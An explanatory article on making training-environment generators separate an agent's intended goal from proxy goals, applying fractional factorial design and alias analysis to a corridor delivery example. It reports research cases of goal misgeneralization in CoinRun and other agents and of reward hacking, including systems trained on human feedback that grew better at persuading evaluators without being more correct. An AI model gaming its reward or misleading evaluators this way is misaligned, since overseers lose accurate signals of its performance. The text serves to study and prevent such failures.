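# Designing training environments so that the intended goal can be told apart from its proxies

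## When training cannot tell a goal from its proxy

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a situation, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward next time. The situations often come from another program, the environment generator, which can produce thousands of game levels or floor plans. Whoever writes the generator decides what varies between situations and what stays the same. If two goals would have earned the same reward in every situation it produced, the reward gives no basis for favouring one over the other, and the agent may come out of training with either. Statisticians have the same problem in experiments, where they cannot separate the effects of two causes that always changed together. Since the 1920s they have developed methods for choosing experimental conditions that make those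 effects separable, and much of that work also applies to environment generators.

### The coin at the end of the level

The classic demonstration, from 2022, uses the video game CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, with obstacles between it and a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and only the coin brings reward. The game's designers wanted to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen, so they made a generator that can build a practically endless supply. The layout changes every time, but the coin is always at the far right.

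Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to get a coin that was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. Training covered 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin lay in a random reachable spot. The agent still skillfully got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin throughout training.

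Measuring how completely the agent had learned the wrong goal takes some care, because any agent that runs to the right will bump into a fair number of coins on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that only ever moves or jumps rightwards got it in 55.50%. They think the remaining 3.63 points plausibly reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They were promoting a proprietary remedy of their own, so a poor score for ordinary training suited them, but an independent replication supports their result. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with the coin at the end earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible. However, the agent that Langosco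 and colleagues trained missed the coin less often than a policy blind to it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on its behaviour.

In the more useful half of the experiment, Langosco and colleagues tested a fix by training a series of agents on mixtures in which some share of the levels had a randomly placed coin. A share of just 2% greatly improved the agents' behaviour on the test levels, and larger shares helped further. That is 2,000 of the 100,000 levels, and fewer than 2,000 can have helped to separate the two goals, since a coin that happens to lie on the way to the right-hand end rewards both alike. Moving the coin in these few levels did much to separate the goals, which varying the layout across all 100,000 had not done. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by scattering the coin over the rightmost 20% of every training level, after which the agent collected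 coins anywhere.

The 2% figure comes from CoinRun and should not be assumed to hold in other environments. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where cheese was always in the top right corner, then gradually widened the region where the cheese could be. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

The wrong goal "go to the end wall" fitted the original CoinRun levels just as well as "go right" did. To find out which of these the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The agent kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. The part that chooses actions had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value reaching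 the wall, even though both were trained on the same levels and the same reward.

### Goal misgeneralization and reward hacking

This failure is called goal misgeneralization. An agent trained with a correct reward stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy there. The intended goal is what the designer wants the agent to pursue, in training and afterwards. A proxy is another goal that earns the same or nearly the same reward in training but calls for different behaviour elsewhere. On Shah and colleagues' account, an agent pursues a goal if its behaviour amounts to doing the corresponding task well, even if it doesn't want anything or contain a representation of a goal.

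An agent that has learned a proxy goal still acts competently when it fails, unlike one that simply breaks down. One agent in the study by Shah and colleagues failed in both ways. Its task is to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know, and during training an expert partner often shows the order by going first. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the bot around every obstacle and kept losing reward, even though it could observe its past reward. It earned far less than the 0 or 1 it would usually have earned by standing still or moving at random.

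Armstrong and colleagues put the definition in symbols. Let R be the intended reward, R′ a proxy, E the set of training environments and E′ the environments that come later. An agent misgeneralizes if both of these hold:

- on E, its policy ≈ the best policy for R′ ≈ the best policy for R;
- on E′, its policy ≈ the best policy for R′, which is not close to the best policy for R.

The designer of a generator directly controls one of these relations, the match on E between the best policy for R′ and the best policy for R. Breaking that match removes the ambiguity. If the match remains, the agent may still happen to learn the intended goal, so Langosco and colleagues list the existence of such a proxy as necessary but not sufficient for failure.

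Reward hacking can look much the same from outside, but it arises because the reward itself is an imperfect substitute for what the designer wanted. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as finding unintended shortcuts that score well without fulfilling the intended goal. In one experiment the report cites, human feedback on answers in effect rewarded persuasion, and AI systems became better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right but no better at getting them right.

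In principle, applying the training reward to an agent's bad behaviour can show whether the agent is exploiting a faulty reward or misgeneralizing. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent exploiting a faulty reward scores highly on it, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly. In CoinRun, for example, such an agent earns nothing when it has passed the coin and is jumping against the right-hand wall.

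The word "proxy" can be confusing here because writers on reward hacking use it for the reward function the designer wrote down. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), for instance, restates a definition in which a true reward and its proxy are "hackable" if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. In goal misgeneralization, the written reward is correct, and the proxy is a goal the agent may learn.

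The check can fail when people supply the reward, because nobody may know what reward they would have given. InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest this may be a case of misgeneralization. If harmful requests were scarce in training, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" would have earned much the same reward. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, and if they preferred the harmful answer, the fault was in the reward. One InstructGPT author guessed that the raters had been divided, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

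The two faults need different fixes. If the reward is wrong, choosing better situations will only teach the wrong thing more thoroughly. Environment design therefore starts from a reward that is correct in every situation the generator can produce.

Even with a correct reward, the problem occurs well beyond arcade games. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, whose values the model had to ask for. When then given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The ten examples fitted "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least once before answering" equally well. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem as particularly pressing for current frontier systems, which go through pre-training, supervised fine-tuning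 and more than one kind of reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their cases on purpose to show the problem, so these cases give little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

### Scenarios as the runs of an experiment

Experimental design has its own names for the parts of this problem. A factor is a property that the experimenter can vary, and a setting is one value that the factor takes. In each run the experimenter fixes every factor at some setting and records a response. NIST's *How do you select and scale the process variables?*, a handbook page for engineers, recommends two settings per factor as the simple and economical choice, and codes them −1 and +1. (Both fields use the word "level", unfortunately for different things. In reinforcement learning it means a whole game stage, in statistics a single value of a single factor. "Scenario"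 for the stage and "setting" for the value avoid the clash.)

Suppose a delivery agent stands in a corridor with a parcel and must choose between a left and a right door. One door has the parcel's address on it, and one door, which may be the same one, is green. The agent earns 1 for entering the door with the address and 0 for entering the other. Let A be the side of the door with the address and B the side of the green door, with −1 for left and +1 for right. A and B can each take two values, so there are four possible scenarios.

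| Scenario | A: door with the address | B: green door | Product A × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 (left) | −1 (left) | +1 |
| 2 | +1 (right) | −1 (left) | −1 |
| 3 | −1 (left) | +1 (right) | −1 |
| 4 | +1 (right) | +1 (right) | +1 |

The last column is +1 where the address and the colour indicate the same door, and −1 where they indicate different doors. It sums to zero over the four scenarios, so columns A and B are orthogonal. In practice, this means that knowing which door is green gives no clue to which one has the address.

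Suppose the generator produces only scenarios 1 and 4, so that columns A and B are identical. A careless programmer could cause this by painting the recipient's door green so that colleagues can follow the videos. ReliaSoft's *DOE Glossary*, part of the manual for a program that analyses experiments, calls two effects aliased when they cannot be distinguished because their columns are identical. Two goals can be aliased in the same sense, and they are partly aliased if their columns agree in most scenarios but not all.

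A line of algebra shows why more practice does not help. Write a for the agent's choice, again −1 for left and +1 for right. The reward is

r = (1 + aA) / 2,

which equals 1 when the choice matches the address and 0 when it does not. An agent that pursues the green door behaves as though the reward were

r′ = (1 + aB) / 2.

The two rewards differ by r − r′ = a(A − B) / 2. In scenarios 1 and 4, A equals B, so the difference is zero whichever door the agent tries, and no amount of exploration can produce a reward that fits one goal but not the other. In scenarios 2 and 3, the difference is +1 or −1 whichever door it tries, so the reward from a single attempt fits only one of the goals. These are distinguishing scenarios, in which pursuing the proxy earns clearly less of the intended reward than pursuing the intended goal. The original CoinRun is narrower still because the coin and the end of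 the level are always on the right, which amounts to repeating scenario 4 100,000 times with different scenery.

### Where training differs from an experiment

A scenario corresponds to a run of an experiment, and the reward corresponds to the response. The learner, meaning the agent together with the algorithm that adjusts it, takes the place of the analyst. In a laboratory, the people who choose the runs usually analyse them too, hoping to find out something they do not know. The designer of a generator already knows that the address matters and the colour does not, and aims to give the learner a set of scenarios and rewards that is consistent with the intended goal but not with its rivals. The learner has no other information about which goal is intended and cannot get extra runs.

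A statistician who analysed scenarios 1 and 4 would report that the data cannot separate address from colour and stop there, but a learner has to open one of the doors. Shah and colleagues note that the goal its behaviour then follows depends on the built-in biases of the model and the training method, and on chance factors such as the network's random starting values.

Training may also teach an agent to pursue a proxy even when the data contain enough information to tell it apart from the goal. In a small grid game that Shah and colleagues devised, an agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn no reward. The sensible policy is to gather shields while monsters are about and apples once they have gone. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always present, and tested it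 on 200-step episodes. It kept collecting shields at the expense of apples long after it had destroyed the monsters, even though its training had rewarded it for some apples and never for a shield. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a proxy can also survive ordinary training if the scenarios that distinguish it from the goal are rare enough.

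Reinforcement learning also differs from a designed experiment in that the agent, rather than an experimenter, sets many of the factors, because its actions affect the data it learns from next. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid games, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster the more of them are left. The agent learns continuously and the world never resets. At first the agent was so clumsy that the grid was nearly always full of trees, and getting better at chopping always increased its reward. "Chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" were therefore aliased, though no programmer had arranged it, because the agent's incompetence fixed the number of trees, the factor that could have separated the two goals. As the agent improved, it cleared most of its worlds completely and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to hold back. In a variant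 where trees could not grow back from zero, it wiped them out permanently.

### Two doors and five factors

The delivery agent avoids that last complication because it makes one choice per scenario, and the generator then supplies the next scenario regardless of that choice. This makes it a convenient test case for methods of choosing scenarios, once it has a few more factors.

| Factor | −1 | +1 |
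|---|---|---|
| A: door with the parcel's address | left | right |
| B: green door | left | right |
| C: nearer door | left | right |
| D: time | night | day |
| E: floor | upper | ground |

A is the intended goal. B and C are possible proxies because "take the green door" and "take the nearer door" are each enough to determine which door to choose. Reward still depends only on A.

Neither D nor E points to a door, so neither can serve as a proxy by itself, but either can change how the agent responds to another factor. For example, the agent might learn to take the green door by day and the other door by night. Under that rule, it picks the right-hand door exactly when the product B × D is +1. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another, and NIST forms the interaction's column by multiplying the two factors' columns row by row.

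NIST also advises checking for combinations that are impossible or impractical, such as a very low pressure with a very high gas flow. The corridor has no such combinations, because either door can carry the address, either can be green, and the agent can start closer to either one, on both floors and at any hour. Five factors with two settings each give 2⁵ = 32 scenarios, and a generator could easily produce them all. But each additional factor doubles the number, and with twenty factors it passes a million.

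## Listing the factors and finding which goals are aliased

The corridor example came with its five factors, but for a working generator someone has to find them. The natural place to start is the program's parameters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* models a generator as a space of free parameters in which each point is one scenario. But a program's parameters cover only what its author chose to vary. In CoinRun, the factor that mattered most was the coin's position, which never varied and so would be missing from such a list. The table should include anything that could differ between training and later use, with each constant entered as a factor with a single setting.

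*Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a full-size table of factors for scenes in which a robot arm handles household objects. The object varies in texture (transparent, mirror-like, diffuse or light-absorbing), shape (cylindrical, dish-like, rod-like or irregular), size, and starting position and orientation, which together take six numbers. The surroundings vary in brightness, colour temperature, shadow direction, surface material and clutter. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists five components of the software around a language-model agent, each with three versions, which gives 243 combinations.

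Xiao and colleagues also describe how people who demonstrate tasks for robots introduce constants into the data without planning to, by laying the objects out in a few fixed arrangements and following their usual order of steps. Such habits are easier to spot in someone else's work, which is a good reason to follow NIST's advice and choose the factors as a team. NIST also recommends being "bold, but not foolish" about how far apart to space each factor's settings.

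### Candidate proxies

The next step is to look for goals that the agent could learn instead of the intended one. Langosco and colleagues sort the proxies in their experiments into four kinds: a direction, a location, a visual feature that happens to identify the goal, and a useful intermediate step toward the goal. A somewhat longer checklist also covers cases from other environments.

| Look at | Question | Example in the corridor |
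|---|---|---|
| Position | Is the goal usually in one place or direction? | The address is mostly on the right-hand door |
| Appearance | Does the goal have a colour, shape or marking of its own? | The recipient's door is green |
| Timing | Does the right choice go with a time of day or a stage of the episode? | Morning parcels all go left |
| Effort | Is the goal usually the easiest option? | The recipient's door is the nearer one |
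| Instruction wording | Does a word in the instruction give away the answer? | "Urgent" parcels all go right |
| Company | What else is always there when the reward arrives? | The recipient has a doormat |

Appearance often needs several rows in the table of factors, because one object has several features. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned more about colour than about shape. Colour and shape were both constant in training, and each needs its own row.

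The factors that accompany a goal include the steps toward it. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

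It helps to write each candidate as an instruction that a short script could follow, such as "take the green door", because the script's reward can then be calculated in every scenario. The list will still be incomplete, and the calculations below may not catch a proxy that is missing from it.

### Missing combinations and faulty rewards

Some combinations in the finished table may be impossible. Suppose the upper floor has only one green door, fixed on the left. A green door on the right never occurs upstairs, which leaves 24 of the 32 scenarios. If the real building has the same restriction, the gap does no harm, because the agent will never encounter the missing scenarios. If only the simulator has the restriction, the agent could learn a proxy that works in training but fails in the real building. The table should therefore record why each combination is missing.

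The designer also needs to know which of the remaining scenarios are distinguishing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes this exact. Let V(π) be the intended reward that a policy π can expect in a scenario, and V* the highest possible. The scenario is distinguishing by a margin C if some policy that is best for the proxy has

V(π) < V* − C.

A scenario is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, so a single exception makes it distinguishing. Suppose a mouse should find cheese, the proxy is reaching the corner of the maze, and the cheese lies on one of two equally short routes to the corner. This scenario is distinguishing because the mouse could take the other route, but it does nothing to correct a mouse that heads for the corner and happens to run into the cheese. A scenario that no policy can solve is non-distinguishing,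 because every policy earns 0 under both goals.

Distinguishing scenarios are also where the reward most needs checking. The paper's guarantees depend on the reward being reliable there, and it warns that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. Programmers tend to debug a reward on ordinary scenarios, where goal and proxy agree and a faulty reward can still score correctly. If the corridor's code detected deliveries by looking for a green door frame, the fault would only show when the green door was not at the address, and every distinguishing scenario would then train the agent to follow the proxy. Two scripts can test for this. One that always goes to the address should earn 1 in every scenario, and one that follows the proxy should earn 0 wherever the proxy and the goal disagree.

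### Products of columns as conditional rules

Now suppose an artist has to model each corridor by hand and has time for only eight. The designer takes all eight combinations of A, B and C and sets the other two factors using the formulas D = AB and E = AC. Then it is day exactly when the door with the address is green, and the scene is on the ground floor exactly when the door with the address is the nearer one.

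| Scenario | A: address | B: green | C: nearer | D = AB: time | E = AC: floor | B × D | C × E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 (left) | −1 (left) | −1 (left) | +1 (day) | +1 (ground) | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 (right) | −1 (left) | −1 (left) | −1 (night) | −1 (upper) | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 (left) | +1 (right) | −1 (left) | −1 (night) | +1 (ground) | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | +1 (right) | +1 (right) | −1 (left) | +1 (day) | −1 (upper) | +1 | +1 |
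| 5 | −1 (left) | −1 (left) | +1 (right) | +1 (day) | −1 (upper) | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | +1 (right) | −1 (left) | +1 (right) | −1 (night) | +1 (ground) | +1 | +1 |
| 7 | −1 (left) | +1 (right) | +1 (right) | −1 (night) | −1 (upper) | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | +1 (right) | +1 (right) | +1 (right) | +1 (day) | +1 (ground) | +1 | +1 |

Comparing the factors only two at a time reveals no problem with this set. Each factor takes each setting four times, and any two of the five factor columns are orthogonal. An agent that always takes the green door is right in four of the eight scenarios, and so is one that always takes the nearer door.

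The last two columns are a problem because both are identical to A. B × D represents the rule "the green door by day, the other door at night". An agent that follows this rule never reads an address, yet it earns full reward in all eight scenarios. So does an agent that follows the C × E rule, "the nearer door on the ground floor, the farther door upstairs". The day-and-night rule picks the wrong door in 16 of the 24 scenarios that the artist did not model.

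### The defining relation

A little algebra finds such rules without a table. As NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* explains, any column multiplied by itself gives a column of +1s, which statisticians call I. Multiplying both sides of D = AB by D gives I = ABD, and multiplying both sides of E = AC by E gives I = ACE. The product of these two is also constant, and since A × A = I, it simplifies to BCDE. The full list is

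I = ABD = ACE = BCDE.

This is the defining relation, the list of products of factors that are constant across the fraction. Its shortest products have three letters, a length that statisticians call the fraction's resolution. To find what is aliased with A, multiply every term by A and cancel the squares:

A = BD = CE = ABCDE.

BC is +1 when the green door is also the nearer one, and DE is +1 by day on the ground floor and at night upstairs. The last rule, ABCDE, is to follow the address if BC and DE have the same sign, and otherwise to take the other door. The signs match in all eight scenarios, so this rule always follows the address. An agent is unlikely to learn such a contrived rule, but the reward does not rule it out.

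Five factors have 32 products, counting I and the single letters, and the defining relation sorts them into eight sets of four. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015), a review of methods for finding which of many factors matter, shows that two columns in such a fraction are either orthogonal or identical up to a sign. A statistician may need all eight sets, but the designer of a generator needs only the one that contains the goal. A proxy is still aliased with the goal if their columns have opposite signs. With D = −AB, the set would include A = −BD, and the rule "the green door at night, the other door by day" would earn full reward.

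Experimenters often accept aliases like these. Lin and Stufken (2025), in *Orthogonal Arrays*, give a 16-run fraction in which the estimated effect of A also includes seven interactions. The estimate can be treated as the effect of A alone if those interactions are negligible. Woods and Lewis report substantial evidence from physical experiments that simple effects are more likely to be important than complicated ones. The corridor's designer, however, knows that the time of day has no effect on the reward, but not whether the learner will pick up a rule that uses the time of day. Treating BD as negligible therefore assumes that the learner won't pick up such a rule, and physical experiments give no evidence about that.

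The defining relation also lists only rules that are single products. A rule in general assigns a door to each of the 32 scenarios. The eight in training settle eight of those choices, which leaves 2²⁴ rules, nearly 17 million, that earn full reward. Most of them are arbitrary lists of exceptions. To check a particular rule that seems plausible, write it as a sum of products. "The green door by day, the nearer door at night" becomes

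a = B(1 + D)/2 + C(1 − D)/2 = (B + BD + C − CD)/2.

The rule's correlation with A is the average of this expression times A over the eight scenarios. BD contributes 1 to that average and the other terms contribute 0, so the correlation is 1/2. Because the reward is (1 + aA)/2, the average reward is (1 + correlation)/2, or 0.75 for this rule.

### Scenario sets that nobody designed

Most generators have no formula like D = AB behind them, and their columns may agree in 60% or 95% of scenarios. The letter algebra cannot handle that. Phoa, Chou and Woods (2017), in *Summary of effect aliasing structure (SEAS)*, use an aliasing index that works for any set of scenarios with two settings per factor. Multiply the chosen columns row by row, average the result over the n scenarios and drop the sign. For A, B and D, this gives

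ρ = |Σ(A × B × D)| / n.

An index of 0 means A and BD are not aliased, 1 means they are fully aliased, and anything in between means they are partly aliased. If the columns are balanced, the index is the size of the correlation between A and BD, and also of the correlation between B and AD.

Lin and Stufken give an example with 11 factors in 12 runs. Any two columns are orthogonal, but the product of two columns, or its negative, agrees with a third in eight of the twelve rows, a correlation of 1/3. If the third column were the goal, the conditional rule given by that product or its negative would earn two thirds of the reward, and the other four rows would provide evidence against it. Woods and Lewis point out that each factor in this set of runs is partly aliased with all 45 two-factor interactions that do not include it. Statisticians used to avoid estimating interactions from such sets,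 and *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (2017) explains how partial aliasing makes these estimates possible.

Suppose 200 corridor scenarios come from a generator that puts the address on the green door 95% of the time. The address and the green door are both on the left in 95 scenarios, both on the right in 95, and on opposite sides in the other ten, five each way. The products A × B add up to 190 − 10 = 180, so the correlation is 180/200 = 0.9. An agent that always takes the green door earns 0.95 on average.

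The alias matrix extends this calculation to many columns at once. Statisticians use it to find out what happens when they fit a model that leaves something out. Let X1 hold the columns in the model, with one row per scenario, and X2 the columns left out. If β1 and β2 are the true coefficients, the fitted coefficients b1 have the expected value

E(b1) = β1 + (X1′X1)⁻¹X1′X2 β2,

where the prime means swapping rows and columns. The alias matrix is (X1′X1)⁻¹X1′X2. JMP's *The Alias Matrix* (2025), part of the manual for a statistics program, describes its entries as the degree of bias that the omitted effects cause.

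For training, it makes sense to put the proxies in X1 and the intended goal in X2, as though the learner had noticed the colour but not yet the address. X1 then consists of a column of 1s and column B, and X2 is column A:

- X1′X1 has 200 in both diagonal places and 0 elsewhere;
- X1′X2 = (0, 180)′;
- the alias matrix is (0, 0.9)′.

A fit that includes only colour (B) therefore credits it with 0.9 of an effect that belongs entirely to the address (A). If the fit also includes A, it assigns the whole effect to A and none to B, because the ten mismatches separate the two effects. The 0.9 measures how good the proxy looks in the data. It does not predict what an agent will learn, because a neural network is not a least-squares fit. Woods and Lewis warn that when several effects are omitted, the biases can add up or cancel, so a small total bias does not rule out aliasing.

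Conditional rules need columns as well. In a 12-run example from JMP, four factors are uncorrelated, yet their interactions can still bias the estimates. The same can happen in the 200 corridor scenarios if the mismatches are bunched together. For example, half the scenarios might take place by day and half at night, with all ten mismatches at night and the nearer door unrelated to the address.

| Rule | Right door in | Correlation with A | Average reward |
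|---|---|---|---|
| Green door | 190 of 200 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Nearer door | 100 of 200 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Green door by day, the other at night | 110 of 200 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Green door by day, address at night | 200 of 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rule in the last row is fully aliased with the goal, even though 5% of scenarios separate colour from address. By day, this generator separates the two no better than one that always puts the address on the green door.

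A rank check can find such a rule before anyone has thought of it. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that one can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Woods and Lewis note that a fit has a unique answer only if the rank equals the number of columns. Put I, A, B, D, AD and BD side by side for the 200 scenarios. Since A = B in every daytime row,

A + AD − B − BD = 0

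in all 200 rows, and the six columns have a rank of only 5. Removing column A leaves the rank at 5, which means that the remaining columns can reproduce the goal exactly.

The result depends on which columns the designer includes. I, A, B and D alone have full rank, so the check would pass without the products. The check also doesn't measure how many scenarios separate the goals. A single daytime mismatch would raise the rank to 6, but one scenario in 200 may be far too few to change what an agent learns.

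Even a carefully chosen fraction becomes irregular if one of its scenarios is impossible. Removing any one of the eight scenarios gives every pair of previously uncorrelated factors a correlation of 1/6 or −1/6, but A and BD are still identical in the other seven.

For factors with more than two settings, counting combinations is often the quickest check. Xiao and colleagues took their first demonstrations along the main diagonal of the factor space, pairing each texture with one shape, so that transparent objects, for instance, were cylindrical. That fills four of the sixteen cells in a table of textures against shapes, so the first round alone cannot separate the two factors. They chose this starting point deliberately, and their method adds more combinations in later rounds.

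### Continuous factors and factors the agent controls

The letter algebra fails for factors such as distance and brightness, which have more than two settings, because a column of distances multiplied by itself does not give I. The alias matrix still works, because Woods and Lewis allow each column to be any known function of the factors. One column can hold the distance in metres, another its square, and a third +1 wherever the distance exceeds some limit.

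These extra columns matter because two factors can match perfectly in part of their range even when their overall correlation is low. Suppose that in 10% of scenarios one door is more than five metres nearer than the other, and the address is then always on the nearer door. In the rest, distance and address are unrelated. The overall correlation between A and C is 0.1, but an agent could still earn full reward by taking the nearer door whenever the gap exceeds five metres and reading the address otherwise. Splitting the range into bands and calculating the correlation within each would reveal this.

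Factors that the agent can influence cause more trouble. Suppose the delivery agent could walk around before opening a door. The generator would still control which door was nearer at the start, but the agent could make either door the nearer one by walking up to it. If we logged the factors when a door opened, C would match A in every successful delivery, even if the wrong door was nearer in half the starting positions. The correlation would then depend on when we measure it and on how the agent behaves.

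Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this dependence into their definition. They measure the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that a stated "base policy" visits. Their proxy is a written reward, as is usual in work on reward hacking, but the same measure applies here. In one example, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers in a traffic simulator. As long as the autonomous cars drive much as people do, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Training the cars to maximise average speed broke this correlation, and commutes became longer than under the base policy. The correlation between proxy and true reward also broke down in pandemic mitigation, blood glucose control and the training of a language model on human feedback. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*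 (2026) keeps the same definition.

A correlation table based on an untrained agent's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the trained agent, and the designer should recalculate it as training goes on. If the proxy can be scripted, the designer can run the script instead and need not decide when to measure. The definition of a distinguishing scenario is based on how much intended reward the script misses in each scenario. In the corridor where the agent can walk about, a script that heads for whichever door is nearer at the start earns only 0.5, so that proxy is not aliased with the goal. By contrast, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* classes mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests as approximately non-distinguishing. Penalising an agent for collecting keys it does not need requires mazes with the proportions reversed, 10 keys and 3 chests.

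## Choosing which combinations to train on

The eight hand-built corridors failed because a rule combining only two factors, such as colour and time of day, could serve as a proxy for the address. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, introduced resolution as a measure of how much experimenters lose when they cannot run every combination. They describe three classes of resolution, written in Roman numerals, which have a direct meaning when the intended goal is a single factor like the address.

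- **Resolution III.** Single factors are not aliased with each other, but they may be aliased with products of two others, as in the eight corridors.
- **Resolution IV.** Single factors are also clear of two-factor products. A product that passes for the goal has to combine at least three other factors.
- **Resolution V.** Two-factor products are clear of each other as well, and a product that passes for the goal has to combine at least four other factors.

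With five factors and eight scenarios, a fraction built from formulas such as D = AB and E = AC can reach resolution III at best, so a higher resolution requires more scenarios. *Tables of 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs*, a textbook appendix, gives the same two formulas for this case and lists no effect as "clear".

### Sixteen corridors

To choose half of all combinations, Box and Hunter write out every combination of all but one of the factors, then set the last factor to the product of the others. For the corridor, this gives E = ABCD.

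| Scenario | A: address | B: green | C: nearer | D: time | E = ABCD: floor | B × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 7 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
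| 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 11 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 12 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 13 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 14 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 15 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 16 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The day-and-night rule, B × D, now matches the address in only eight of the sixteen scenarios, which is no better than guessing. The defining relation is I = ABCDE, so the resolution is V, and multiplying by A leaves a single alias:

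A = BCDE.

In words, this rule is to count how many of four statements are true and go right if the count is even: the green door is on the left, the nearer door is on the left, it is night, and the floor is the upper one. An agent that learned this rule would earn full reward in training but choose the wrong door in all 16 scenarios that the artist left out.

The number of rules that earn full reward falls from 2²⁴ to 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Apart from the goal, BCDE is the only one that uses fewer than five factors.

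### Strength and what it guarantees

Fractions built from formulas are a type of orthogonal array, which the statistician C. R. Rao introduced in the 1940s. An array has strength t if, for any t factors, every combination of their settings appears equally often. Lin and Stufken note that for fractions built from formulas, with two settings per factor, the resolution is one more than the strength. The set of eight corridors therefore has strength 2, and the set of sixteen has strength 4.

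Strength gives a guarantee about any two different rules that together depend on at most t factors. The rules can take any form, including forms that are not single products.

1. Because the rules differ, they choose different doors for at least one combination of settings of those m factors.
2. The m factors have 2ᵐ combinations, and each makes up exactly 1/2ᵐ of the scenarios.
3. The rules therefore disagree in at least 1/2ᵐ of the scenarios, which is never less than 1/2ᵗ.

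Suppose one of the two rules is the intended goal. At strength 4, any other rule that uses the address and up to three more factors is wrong in at least 1/16 of the scenarios, and some are wrong in only 1/16. For example, an agent might follow the address, except that it always goes right by day when the right-hand door is both green and nearer. It makes a mistake only in scenario 15, so it earns 15/16 of the reward.

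Rules that ignore the address do much worse. For each combination of up to t − 1 other factors, the address is on the left as often as on the right, so a rule that uses only those factors is right exactly half the time. For example, the rule "the green door by day, the nearer door at night" scored 0.75 in the eight corridors but only 0.5 in the sixteen.

With s settings per factor and strength t, the minimum disagreement becomes 1/sᵗ. Bai and colleagues used this method at strength 2 to choose 18 of their 243 software combinations. The guarantee covers only the factors in the table. A learner may also still give too little weight to one scenario in sixteen.

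### Moving only the address

Resolution treats all factors alike, but the designer of a generator cares mainly about the aliases of one factor. Box and Hunter describe repeating the fraction with one factor's signs reversed, which favours that factor. They intended this for follow-up experiments. In the corridor, the artist builds no new scenes. The generator shows each of the original eight twice, with the address on one door and then on the other.

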